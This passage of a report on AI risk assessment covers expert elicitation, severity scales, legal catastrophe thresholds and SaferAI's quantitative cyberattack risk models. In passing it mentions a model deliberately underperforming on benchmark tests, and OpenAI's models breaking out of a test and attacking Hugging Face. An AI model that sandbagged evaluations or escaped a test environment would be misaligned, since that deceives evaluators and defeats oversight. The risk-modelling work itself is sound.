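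Discussion strengthens the dependence. By Lorenz and Fritz's measure, the spread of estimates in SaferAI's human panel shrank by about a quarter between rounds. Parry and colleagues' forecasters also moved closer together after seeing the trial results and each other's forecasts. The trial results were new evidence, and the other forecasts may have been too if they came with good reasons, but forecasters may also have moved just to avoid standing out. A narrow range after discussion is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than an equally narrow range before it.

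A badly worded question can skew a whole panel's estimates. In the ransomware study, the briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 by those who do. When Lorenz and Fritz gave it to simulated panels, four of the five panellists in each started from the product of the two figures, $165,000, although the question was only about the payment. The panels seemed to really disagree with the human experts until the researchers read the panellists' reasons and reworded the question.

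Finally, combining experts' estimates into one number can hide how much they disagree. Suppose five experts put the yearly probability of a disaster at 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. The median is 0.3% and the mean is about 1.3%. The mean is higher than four of the five estimates because it depends mostly on the 5% estimate, while the median would stay the same even if that expert had said 50%. A decision-maker given only the median or the mean could not tell that the highest estimate is 1,000 times the lowest.

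More discussion won't necessarily resolve disagreements about likelihood. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it were roughly 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe, so an average of their estimates would not represent either group's view. The Institute expected the gap to narrow by only about one point.

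### Testing and weighting the experts

Organisers can test experts on calibration questions, whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't. SaferAI gives its experts simple exercises of this kind as practice, and brings in superforecasters to probe the experts' reasoning during the discussion, but it gives every expert's estimate equal weight in the final calculation.

Roger Cooke's "classical model" uses the test results to set the weights. For each calibration question, an expert gives three values: one she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. If she is well calibrated, then over many questions about 5% of the true answers will fall below her lowest value, 45% in each of the two middle intervals and 5% above her highest. Her calibration score, C, is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed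 if her stated percentages were correct. Her information score, I, is higher when her ranges are narrower. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the others are weighted in proportion to:

C × I

Suppose two experts answer ten questions. For the first, the true answers fall into the four intervals 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, which gives a calibration score of about 0.83. For the second, the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten answers are outside her 90% ranges and her score is about 0.002. Her ranges would have to be hundreds of times more informative to make up for this low score, so experts can't gain influence just by sounding certain.

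Performance weighting works only if skill at the calibration questions carries over to the question of interest. Calibration questions are easy to write about benchmark scores or past cyberattacks, but very hard to write about engineered pandemics. Weighting by performance on the laboratory trial would have favoured superforecasters over virologists, but the most accurate participants' outbreak forecasts were not very different from everyone else's. Weighting may also make little difference to the result. In a 2019 study of ice sheets and sea-level rise that Lorenz and Fritz re-examined, the performance-weighted median for 2050 under strong warming was close to the equally weighted one.

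However it weights the experts, a developer can publish each one's first and second estimates, ranges and reasons, anonymously if necessary, along with the exact questions and the briefing. Readers can then see whether a median of 0.3% came from near agreement or from two opposing groups. SaferAI keeps some of this disagreement in its results by drawing all the values in each simulated outcome from a single expert. It advises against using its exact numbers for decisions yet, but publishes them so that other experts can identify the estimates they dispute.

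## Estimating impact: how severity is measured

Experts who agree on how likely an event is may still disagree about how bad it would be, often partly because they use the same words differently. One assessor may use "severe" to mean ten deaths and another to mean ten thousand, so a developer needs a common scale before it can compare their answers.

### Building a scale

The assessor first chooses a unit of harm, usually deaths or money because governments and insurers keep records of both. The assessor then divides the range into bands with numerical limits. The invented scale below counts deaths and economic losses in the EU during the first year after an event begins. An event belongs in the highest band it reaches on either measure.

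| Band | Deaths | Economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Fewer than 10 | Under €100 million |
| 2. Serious | At least 10 | At least €100 million |
| 3. Major | At least 100 | At least €1 billion |
| 4. Severe | At least 1,000 | At least €10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | At least 10,000 | At least €100 billion |

Each band edge is ten times the one before, because estimates of rare harms are seldom precise enough for finer divisions. Every edge also equates one death with €10 million, which puts a price on a life even if nobody discussed it. Oddly, an event with 99 deaths and €990 million in losses falls in band 2, while one with 100 deaths and no losses falls in band 3. The top band has no ceiling, so events with 10,000 deaths and 10 million deaths would share a row in a risk matrix.

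The severity band can change with the period over which harm is counted and the population included. Suppose a cyberattack on hospitals kills six people in the first week, and another 30 die over the following year because their treatment started late. The attack falls in band 1 if the assessor counts only the first week's deaths, but in band 2 if the count includes the following year. If the attack also disables hospitals outside the EU, the band also depends on whether the assessor counts patients there.

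The assessor also has to say whether the severity figure describes a typical case, an average or an extreme, because the same kind of attack does different amounts of damage each time. The likelihood estimate must cover the same cases as that figure. If a scenario has a 2% chance of happening in a year and the severity figure describes the worst one in 20 cases, the likelihood to use is 0.1% a year. Using the full 2% would overstate the risk.

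### Where laws and companies draw the line

*California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025), a law on advanced AI models, defines a "catastrophic" risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

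New York initially set a higher threshold than California for the number of people harmed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives New York's thresholds as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages. On 27 March 2026, the governor signed an amendment that aligns key definitions with California's and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Assembly's text of that amendment to the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's figures. California had also considered a threshold of 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft.

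OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, one of its criteria for tracking a risk, is much higher, at thousands of people harmed or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. When OpenAI (2026) published its legal compliance framework in May, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. OpenAI's rewrite of the Preparedness Framework may change this definition.

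The last column below divides the money by the number of people. For OpenAI, it assumes 2,000 people and $200 billion.

| Line | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, and New York as amended | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | $20 million |
| New York, 2025 version | 100 or more dead | $1 billion in damages | $10 million |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | About $100 million |

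These ratios may be unintended, but a developer that builds its bands around one of the lines also adopts its ratio. The lines also differ enough that an attack killing 500 people would be far over California's and still below OpenAI's.

Both state laws count single incidents, so a model that contributed to 20 separate attacks, each costing $100 million, would not cross the $1 billion threshold. New York's law excludes falls in share prices, which are often the most visible loss when a large company is hacked. Both laws also exclude risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, which brings them closer to measuring the risk that a model adds.

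The Code, by Samwald and colleagues, sets no numerical threshold for severity. Its deadlines for reporting serious incidents make a poor severity scale, because a cybersecurity breach that injures nobody has a shorter deadline than a death. Developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or an infringement of fundamental rights. The deadlines most likely reflect how urgently other people need a warning.

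### How the features in Appendix 1.2 change a score

The six features in Appendix 1.2 can also change a severity estimate, but the Code doesn't explain how. The table gives one reasonable way to handle each, with invented figures.

| Feature | Effect on the estimate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grows with capability | The score applies only to the version assessed | A stronger model finds flaws in more kinds of hospital software |
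| Grows with reach | Multiply the harm per person by the number exposed | A €20 loss for each of 10 million users is €200 million |
| High speed | Estimate how far the harm spreads before anyone can stop it | An attack that starts in 10 hospitals and doubles daily reaches 80 by day 3 and 640 by day 6 |
| Cascading effects | Add the harms that the first one sets off | Pharmacies lose their systems along with the hospitals |
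| Hard to reverse | Count for longer | A loss of €100 million a year costs €2 billion over 20 years |
| Asymmetric impact | Mostly raises likelihood, because few actors are enough | A safeguard that stops 99 of 100 attackers still leaves one |

Adding a point to the score for each feature present is simpler, but it can count the same harm twice. If the estimate of 640 hospitals already accounts for the speed of the attack, an extra point for speed exaggerates the severity. An extra point for a cascade also double-counts if the second harm has its own scenario elsewhere in the assessment.

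Irreversibility is the best candidate for a separate mark. The illustrative scale covers only the first year of harm, so the €100 million loss would fall in band 2 whether it lasted one year or 20. Even if the scale covered a longer period, a total in euros wouldn't reflect that a permanent harm removes the chance to correct a mistake.

### Measuring reach

Reach is the easiest of these features to count. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy et al., 2025), an external study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, defines it as the number of people who interact directly with a model, for example by typing a question into a chatbot. The researchers exclude indirect exposure, such as reading an article that a chatbot wrote, because otherwise nearly every internet user would be within reach of every major model.

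Under their proposal, each company that gives people access to a model, including companies that host someone else's, would report its number of monthly users if it exceeded a threshold, probably in the thousands. A user is someone who sends more than a minimum number of requests in the month. For websites without registration, the company would count IP addresses instead. The regulator would add up the figures for each model and treat its reach as relevant to systemic risk if the total exceeded a second threshold, perhaps in the millions.

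The count has known errors. A company that builds an app on the model may appear as one user even when thousands of people use the app, so the proposal has the app's provider report its users too. People who use a model through two providers are counted twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have a negligible effect on the total. They reject download figures and social-media mentions because these measure popularity instead of use. They also reject surveys because most people don't know which model version they are using.

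The study proposes reach as a way to help decide which models pose systemic risk, not as a severity score. An assessor can still use the user count as the number of people exposed, but would need separate evidence of the harm to each. Suppose a politically biased model has 40 million users and changes the opinions of between 0.01% and 1% of them. It would affect between 4,000 and 400,000 people, and a more accurate user count would barely narrow that range. The user count is also a poor measure of the risk from a model with a few hundred users who all run power stations, a kind of risk the study leaves out of scope.

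Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned with bias in ordinary use, where each conversation has a small effect but millions of them might shift public opinion or reinforce prejudice. They argue that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but that its harms are "almost certainly materialising right now". They infer these harms from how widely people use the models, and do not measure them. Their claim about catastrophe is open to doubt if harms other than bias count. For instance, if a popular model repeatedly wrote the same security flaw into its users' software, one attacker could exploit all of it at once.

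Röttger and colleagues point out that a model's biases can matter even if the model isn't among the most capable. Recital 111 of the AI Act supports treating reach as a separate ground for classifying a model, but Article 3(65) limits systemic risks to those specific to high-impact capabilities. A developer could use that wording to leave an ordinary bias off its list of systemic risks, however many people it affected.

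### When one event in a hundred dominates the average

For some harms, most events are small and a few are enormous. Such distributions have a "heavy tail", and epidemics are a familiar example. Suppose a certain kind of cyberattack usually costs €1 million, but one in a hundred costs 1,000 times as much. The average cost is:

0.99 × €1 million + 0.01 × €1,000 million = €10.99 million

The rare attack accounts for €10 million of this average, or 91%. No attack costs close to €11 million, so a hospital group that set aside that amount for the next attack would have far too much money in 99 cases out of 100 and only a small fraction of what it needed in the other.

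This average is also very hard to estimate from past events. An analyst with records of 50 attacks has a 61% chance of seeing no large attack, and would then report an average of €1 million. With exactly one large attack in the records, the average would be about €21 million. No set of 50 records can produce an average near the true €11 million. By the rule of three, the analyst would need about 300 records for a 95% chance of seeing even one large attack.

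Expert judgement doesn't remove the difficulty, because the average depends mostly on the chance of a large attack, for which there is the least evidence. The average falls to €6 million if the true chance is 0.5% and rises to €21 million if it is 2%.

Ziosi and colleagues mention two financial measures of tail risk that AI developers could use. Value at risk is the loss that a chosen share of events does not exceed. In this example, exactly 99 attacks in 100 cost €1 million, so the 99% value at risk is only €1 million, however large the remaining loss is. Conditional value at risk is the average of the losses beyond the cut-off, which is €1 billion for the worst 1% of attacks. A developer could report the typical loss, the average loss and the conditional value at risk together, or use Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve, which shows the whole range of losses.

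### Harms without a common unit

Deaths and euros are poor measures of several harms that the Code tells developers to consider. It is unclear what to count even for manipulation, one of the four mandatory risks. An assessor could count the people who saw a campaign, the people who changed their minds or the votes that changed. Twenty thousand changed votes might decide one election but not another, although the interference with each voter is the same.

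A loss of rights is hard to score because the number of people affected doesn't show how much the loss mattered to each of them. An assessor can count the people whose private messages a company exposed, but the exposure may have mattered more to a dissident than to someone with little to hide. Slow social change may have no incident to count. If people gradually come to rely on a few models for their news, the assessor has no clear date on which to start a one-year period.

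Ziosi and colleagues report that discrimination and human-rights harms are hard to estimate clearly, even in words instead of numbers. They also warn that numerical scores can give a false sense of precision, particularly when used to compare different kinds of risk. The Code accepts estimates in words, so a developer need not put a monetary value on a manipulation risk.

There is still a good case for measuring all harms on one scale. A company with a limited safety budget has to choose between work on manipulation and work on cyberattacks, and its choice implies a comparison even if it never writes one down. If the company states how it converts one harm into the other, outsiders can object to the conversion rate. Harms without a number may also receive no weight. The state laws' thresholds, for example, count casualties and property damage but not lost rights.

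A single total can hide the most important disagreement, which is how to weigh one kind of harm against another. Suppose one scenario would kill 100 people and another would expose the private messages of a million. If the assessor treats 5,000 exposures as equivalent to one death, the second scenario counts as 200 deaths and ranks first. At 20,000 exposures per death, it counts as 50 and ranks second. The order changes at 10,000, and no experiment could establish whether the right figure is above or below that. Using money as the common unit adds another problem if the assessor values harm by lost income, because the same injury then counts for more when it happens to a richer person.

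Both common and separate scales involve ethical judgements. A common scale treats harms as interchangeable, so preventing enough fraud could make up for a lost right. Even counting deaths involves such a judgement, because it gives every death equal weight, whereas counting lost years of life gives more weight to the young. Separate scales reflect the view that some losses should not be traded against others, but they can still imply an exchange rate if they share the same labels. For example, if band 4 means at least 1,000 deaths on one scale and "changes the result of a national election" on the manipulation scale, a developer that compares bands treats the two as equally severe.

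Separate scales are the better default under the Code because each risk has to be acceptable on its own, and a developer can judge that without converting one kind of harm into another. The developer does have to compare different harms when it ranks them or judges the overall risk. It could then publish several plausible conversion rates and show which rankings change. If the order of manipulation and cyberattacks, for example, depends on the rate, the people affected have a strong claim to be consulted about which rate to use.

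## Combining the evidence in a quantitative risk model

A developer may have estimated how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. It still has to combine those numbers into an estimate of risk. SaferAI has published one of the first complete methods for doing this with AI, together with the results of applying it to cyberattacks. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues set out six steps:

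1. **Scenarios.** Choose a set of attacks to model, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method.
2. **Parameters.** Break each scenario into quantities that somebody can estimate separately.
3. **Baseline.** Estimate each quantity for attackers who get no significant help from AI.
4. **Key risk indicators.** Choose measurable facts about an AI model, such as benchmark scores, as indirect evidence for the quantities.
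5. **Uplift.** Ask experts how each quantity would change as the indicator rises.
6. **Aggregation.** Combine the quantities, and the uncertainty about them, into an estimate for the whole scenario.

For deliberate misuse, the quantities fit into one equation:

yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

The result is an expected value, the average over many imagined years. Murray and colleagues count actors and attempts separately because AI may attract people who would not otherwise have attacked, and it may also let existing attackers work faster.

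### A worked example

The invented figures below describe ransomware attacks on small companies. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

| Quantity | Baseline | With the AI model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 300 | × 1.5 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 8 | × 1.6 |
| Step 1: get into the network | 0.5 | 0.6 | × 1.2 |
| Step 2: gain administrator rights | 0.4 | 0.5 | × 1.25 |
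| Step 3: disable the backups | 0.2 | 0.2 | × 1 |
| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $500,000 | × 1 |
| **Expected harm per year** | **$20 million** | **$72 million** | **× 3.6** |

In the baseline, the groups make 1,000 attempts a year and 4% succeed, which gives 40 successful attacks. With the AI model they make 2,400 attempts and 6% succeed, which gives 144. The added risk is $52 million a year.

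The extra attempts multiply the harm by 2.4 and the higher success rate multiplies it by 1.5. A developer that tested only the model's hacking skills could detect the higher success rate but would miss the extra attempts, which have the larger effect.

The AI model does not help with step 3, so backups still stop four-fifths of the attackers who get that far. A better model would add most to the harm at this step. Raising the probability of step 3 by ten percentage points would increase the harm by 50%, whereas a further ten points would increase it by 17% at step 1 and 20% at step 2. The developer should therefore check carefully whether its next model can disable backups.

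Of the $52 million increase, the extra attempts alone would add $28 million and the higher success rate alone would add $10 million. The other $14 million arises only when both happen together, so it can't be assigned to either effect alone. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues solve this by comparing the logarithms of the multipliers, because logarithms add when the multipliers are multiplied. On that measure, extra attempts account for 68% of the increase here and the higher success rate for 32%.

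### Steps in sequence and alternative routes

The example multiplies the probabilities of the three steps because the attackers must complete all of them, which engineers call an AND gate. The result is exact only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. The 0.4 for step 2 must therefore be the share of attackers *already inside the network* who gain administrator rights.

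Sometimes attackers have several routes to the same goal and need only one to work, which is an OR gate. Imagine that they can get into a network by deceiving an employee, which works 30% of the time, or through an unpatched flaw, which works 20% of the time. If they try both and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one works is one minus the chance that both fail:

1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44

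Adding the two probabilities would give 50%, because it counts twice the cases in which both routes work.

Murray and colleagues also use a "CHOICE" gate for attackers who must commit to one route. A spy might smuggle data out through disguised internet traffic or on an insider's USB stick, but trying both would increase the risk of exposure. If 60% of attackers chose a route that works 30% of the time and the rest chose one that works 20% of the time, the overall probability of success would be 26%.

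In the cyber study, the steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 tactics. "Initial access", for example, means getting into a network, and "lateral movement" means spreading from one computer to another. The researchers decided against mapping every path through one typical network because real networks differ so much, data on specific set-ups are sparse, and experts would have had to estimate far too many values.

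### From a benchmark task to a probability

A key risk indicator could be a red-teaming result, an uplift trial result or a count of incidents. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks because they are cheap and developers can run the same one on every new model. As a result, other kinds of evidence affect the calculation mainly through the baseline and the information that experts receive. Ziosi and colleagues say that more research is needed on how to systematically combine usage data, incidents, capability tests and uplift trials.

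For the cyber study, Murray and colleagues looked at 24 benchmarks. They rejected most of them, often because the tasks were multiple-choice questions or because another AI model did the marking. They kept two:

- **Cybench** has 40 tasks from hacking competitions. The researchers ranked them by how long the fastest human team took.
- **BountyBench** has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. An AI model ranked these tasks by difficulty in four different ways, the researchers combined the rankings, and a human expert checked a sample.

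About five tasks of increasing difficulty define the levels of AI capability that the experts consider. For step 1 of the ransomware example, their answers might look like this:

| Hardest task reliably solved | Probability of getting into the network |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 50% |
| Task A | 52% |
| Task B | 55% |
| Task C | 60% |
| Task D | 68% |
| Task E | 75% |

The AI model in the worked example reliably solves task C but not task D, so its probability is 60%. If the developer's next model solves task D, the developer can use a probability of 68% without consulting the experts again. The developer can also estimate the risk from a model that doesn't exist yet, which no uplift trial can do.

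Every row of this table is still a judgement. Nobody has data on how often criminals break into networks using a model that solves task C. AI models also don't solve tasks in a consistent order, so one that solves task D may fail task B, and the developer then has to approximate. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving attackers access. For steps that involve it, the experts had to guess from a model's skill at quite different tasks.

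Using two benchmarks for the same step would help, but five tasks from each would make 25 combinations to estimate instead of five. The table also stops being useful once models solve task E.

### Ranges and Monte Carlo simulation

Each expert's lowest, highest and most likely values form a three-point estimate. The PERT distribution, which project planners use for uncertain durations, turns it into a smooth curve. If a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest, its mean is:

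(a + 4m + b) / 6

For a step with bounds of 1% and 19% and a most likely value of 4%, the mean is (1 + 16 + 19) / 6 = 6%. The mean is higher than the most likely value because the range extends much further above that value than below it.

The difference matters because expected harm depends on means. If an attack had three such steps and the errors were independent, multiplying the most likely values would give 0.0064%, while multiplying the means would give 0.0216%, more than three times as much.

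SaferAI uses the PERT distribution for quantities such as damage. For probabilities, it uses the closely related beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. A computer fits each curve to the expert's range and stated confidence.

Multiplying several curves by hand is impractical, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value at random from each curve, calculates the yearly harm, and repeats this thousands of times. Three draws for the ransomware example might be:

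| Draw | Groups | Attempts per group | Probability of success | Damage per success | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 6 | 5% | $400,000 | $30 million |
| 2 | 320 | 9 | 7% | $500,000 | $101 million |
| 3 | 400 | 10 | 3% | $900,000 | $108 million |

After 10,000 draws, the analyst sorts the results. If 9,000 of them are above $25 million, the analyst can report 90% confidence that the expected harm exceeds $25 million, provided the risk model and the experts' ranges are right.

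Multiplying uncertain factors quickly widens the range of the result. Suppose the middle estimate is $72 million and each of the four factors in the main equation has a 90% range from half to double its estimated value. If the errors are independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the total runs from $18 million to $288 million. If all four errors always go in the same direction, it runs from $4.5 million to about $1.2 billion.

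### Bayesian networks

Errors and outcomes often go in the same direction because they share a cause. A Bayesian network can account for this in the calculation. It is a diagram in which each box stands for something uncertain and arrows show which boxes directly affect others. Each box has a set of probabilities that depend only on the boxes pointing to it.

Suppose half of the groups that attempt a two-step attack are skilled and complete each step 80% of the time, while the other half are unskilled and complete each step 20% of the time. The average success rate for each step is 50%, so multiplying the two averages gives 25% for the whole attack. The true figure is 34%, the average of 64% for skilled groups and 4% for unskilled ones.

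In the network, a box for skill has arrows to both steps. If an analyst learns that a group has completed the first step, the network raises the probability that the group is skilled from 50% to 80%, and the probability of the second step from 50% to 68%. Multiplying the first step's 50% probability by 68% gives the correct probability of completing both steps, 34%.

In SaferAI's cyber models, the benchmark score is such a shared box, so a high score raises the probability of many steps at once. The networks are otherwise simple. They are built to give the probability that the whole attack succeeds, and Murray and colleagues say that they cannot answer every question an analyst might ask, such as how success at any given step changes the probability of another.

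### Nine models of cyberattacks

The cyber study contains nine risk models. At one end of the range, an amateur sends fraudulent emails, and at the other, a leading state's spies steal weapons designs. All nine measure harm as yearly economic damage in dollars. Murray and colleagues compare the baseline with two levels of AI. The first is the state of the art in late 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of Cybench and an OpenAI coding tool had solved 12.5% of BountyBench. The second is a hypothetical AI model that reliably solves every task in both benchmarks.

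| Measure | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Above the baseline in seven of nine scenarios | Generally higher again |
| Probability that an attack succeeds | Above the baseline in all scenarios but data theft and espionage | Higher again in all scenarios but espionage, where it hardly changes |
| Number of attacks | Largest rises in email fraud and data theft, with a fall in espionage | Largest rises in the same two scenarios |

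The AI of late 2025 increased expected harm most in the scenario with an amateur email fraudster. The estimates reflect AI's usefulness for writing personalised messages and researching their recipients. Otherwise, there was no clear link between attackers' skill and how much AI helped them. Among the 14 tactics, AI made the most difference to gaining initial access, running malicious code and causing the final damage, but the results varied widely between scenarios.

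No single factor in the equation explained most of the increase across the nine models. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor, unlike in the invented example above. Language models simulating experts supplied most of the estimates, and their rationales were that more frequent attacks would increase the risk of arrest and that many criminals lack the infrastructure for them.

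The researchers also modelled ransomware and sabotage twice each, against smaller and then larger targets, to see whether AI would let attackers move on to better-defended victims. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware. For sabotage of power companies, AI drew relatively more attackers to large targets, but successful attacks grew more slowly there than against small ones.

#### How far to trust the results

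The human panel assessed only ransomware attacks on smaller companies, and some of its estimates of the increase in risk were more than ten times those of the simulated experts. The other eight results use the simulated experts' estimates, which one human expert reviewed for plausibility. Murray and colleagues accept that these eight results may be systematically too low. The methodology paper attributes the gap partly to the simulated experts' doubts that a model able to solve every competition puzzle would help much in a real attack.

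In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected harm fell below the baseline with the AI of late 2025. This could be because unreliable AI tools hinder skilled attackers, as the simulated experts argued. Murray and colleagues also identify a cause in the simulated experts' estimates, which often had narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline.

This can lower the result under the PERT formula. With a baseline range of 1% to 19% and a most likely value of 4%, the mean is 6%. If a simulated expert then raises the most likely value to 5% but gives a range of 3% to 7%, the mean falls to 5%, even though the higher most likely value implies that AI helps the attacker. The two falls are therefore weak evidence that AI makes any attacker less effective.

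Uncertainty about total harm grew with AI capability in almost all nine scenarios. In the human experts' estimates, a minority of very high values pulled the average increase in risk above three quarters of the simulated values. The extremes of these estimates also spread further as capability rose, which makes sense because nobody has seen such capable models in use. The simulated experts' ranges showed no such pattern. All four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty, so better data on any one of them would not be enough to resolve it.

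The nine risk models also assume that attackers have full use of the AI model and that defenders don't respond. Murray and colleagues defend the first assumption by noting that people can still get round the safeguards on leading AI models, and the second by arguing that attackers tend to adopt AI faster than defenders. Both assumptions are reasonable for showing how much harm could result if safeguards fail. To estimate the risk from its actual product, a developer would need to add a factor for the chance that attackers obtain unrestricted access, which Murray and colleagues say the method allows.

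### Two simpler calculations

Wisakanto and colleagues offer a shorter formula, which Murray and colleagues reproduce:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if misused)

If an analyst judged these at 80%, 5% and 1% over a year, the probability would be 0.04%, or one in 2,500. Wisakanto and colleagues would report a broad likelihood band instead of that exact figure. Their bands span orders of magnitude, and they rate severity on a separate scale from marginal to globally catastrophic. If the band here ran from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, doubling or halving the estimate would leave it in the same band.

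The bands reflect how little the analyst knows, and an assessor can complete the calculation in a day instead of a month. However, the three factors leave out details that a developer may need. In the ransomware example, an assessor would fold the rises in attempts and success into broad judgements about misuse and harm, and would not record the unaffected third step at all. The short formula is therefore better than SaferAI's method for a first look at many risks, but worse for a close look at a few.

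According to Murray and colleagues, Righetti and Halstead take hypothetical results of benchmarks and uplift trials and estimate how much each would change the probability of a catastrophe. For example, they ask how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza.

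In an invented example, one person with this training attempts such an attack every ten years, 5% of such people can make the virus without AI, and one release in ten causes an epidemic. The yearly probability of an epidemic is then 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.05%. If AI raises the 5% to 15%, the yearly probability triples to 0.15%. If there were one attempt every year, both probabilities would be ten times higher. A laboratory trial can measure the increase from 5% to 15%, but not how often people would attempt an attack.

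As with SaferAI's benchmark tables, the developer can know before a test what each possible result would imply, which makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome one. Righetti and Halstead also cover uplift trial results, whereas SaferAI has so far used only benchmarks.

### Quantities that move together

The equation multiplies the average number of attackers by the average success rate. That is correct only if the two are unrelated, and they probably aren't, because more people will attempt an attack that usually works.

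In the ransomware example, the averages of 300 groups and a 6% success rate could come from two equally likely cases. In one, the AI model is very helpful to criminals, so 500 groups attack and 10% of attempts succeed. In the other, it is almost useless, so 100 groups attack and 2% succeed. With eight attempts per group, the expected harm is $200 million in the first case and $8 million in the second. The average of the two is $104 million, whereas the simple equation gives $72 million.

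Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out this link for computational reasons. They argue that the benchmark score accounts for some of the connections between quantities, because every estimate assumes the same level of AI capability. They also draw all the values in each simulated outcome from one expert, so the result fully reflects the views of an expert who is pessimistic about everything. These measures reduce the error but cannot remove it, because people who know a model's exact score can still disagree about how useful it is to criminals.

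A fault in the benchmark test would be worse. If the testers failed to bring out the AI model's full ability, or the model underperformed on purpose, the developer would read the wrong row of every table, and every scenario would look safer than it is. Murray and colleagues expect the probability of such a fault to matter more than any other number once risk models include it. Their current risk models leave it out and assume that the test results are accurate.

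### Routes that nobody included

An OR gate covers only the routes that the analyst has thought of. The standard remedy is to add a "leak" term for all the others. If an unknown third route into the network had a 5% chance of working, the earlier figure of 44% would rise to about 47%. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity and do not claim to have included every path. The omission can only make success look less likely, and it is easy to correct, although the size of the leak would be a guess.

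Some attacks branch in ways that a single risk model can't represent. In one of the cyber study's nine scenarios, criminals steal passwords and sell them. Most of the damage comes later, when buyers use the passwords for different purposes. Murray and colleagues modelled only the sales that lead to ransomware, and estimated that part roughly. They suggest improving on this by linking several risk models in a chain.

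Treating each step as a complete success or failure also distorts the estimate. A cybersecurity expert who reviewed the step in which criminals collect confidential files pointed out that getting about 60% of the files they want is often enough for blackmail. An estimate that counted this as a failure would be too low.

Entirely new kinds of attack are the hardest to include. For example, experts told SaferAI that an AI agent might itself become the attacker. Murray and colleagues accept that their selection favours familiar attacks, but argue that new ones probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. Seven months after they published this, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. One incident with limited damage doesn't disprove their claim about the total risk, but it suggests that a developer should reserve some of the estimate for attackers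 not included in the risk model.

### Averages that hide disasters

SaferAI's simulations describe uncertainty about the average yearly harm but leave out variation from one year to the next. This omission matters little for frequent attacks but a great deal for rare ones.

If an attack on a power grid has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $10 billion, the expected harm is $100 million a year. If the experts knew both figures exactly, every draw in the simulation would give $100 million. The output would not show that most years cost nothing and one in a hundred costs $10 billion.

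A simulation of this kind can support the statement that the *expected* damage probably exceeds some amount. It does not support statements of the form "X % probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages", which appear in the methodology paper's abstract. To estimate the chance that damages reach $10 billion in a year, the analyst needs a second layer of simulation that generates many individual years from each draw. Murray and colleagues list this as a possible extension that they left out to keep the first version simple.

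They also warn that their method probably underestimates the total when a few extreme events cause most of the damage, because experts struggle to account for such events when estimating an average. They recommend modelling extreme losses separately. Until somebody does so for AI, a developer should not use an expected value from such a model as its only measure of a catastrophic risk.

### Precision and the lack of outcomes

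A figure such as $72 million looks more certain than the judgements behind it, and Ziosi and colleagues warn against this false precision. SaferAI replies that verbal descriptions are worse, because nobody can disprove a claim that a model will "significantly" increase harm, whereas a prediction that damage will rise tenfold can be proved wrong.

SaferAI is right about this, provided that the developer publishes the range and the inputs along with the total. Separating relative results from absolute ones also helps. If the damage per attack in the ransomware example were really $1 million, both totals would double, but the AI model would still multiply the harm by 3.6. An error that scales the baseline and the new estimate equally cancels out of their ratio, but it still affects a comparison of ransomware with espionage, or of $72 million with a fixed limit. In the cyber study, Murray and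 colleagues recommend their findings only for relative and directional uses, such as setting priorities.

Other industries do use absolute limits. American aviation rules, for instance, require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Aviation engineers can draw on long records of how parts fail, whereas AI developers have very few recorded outcomes to check their estimates against.

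SaferAI has therefore relied mostly on consistency checks. When its simulated experts estimated the same effects from Cybench and from BountyBench, their answers differed by at most 3.6 percentage points, so choosing one benchmark over the other made little difference. Both answers could still be wrong, as Murray and colleagues say of such checks in general.

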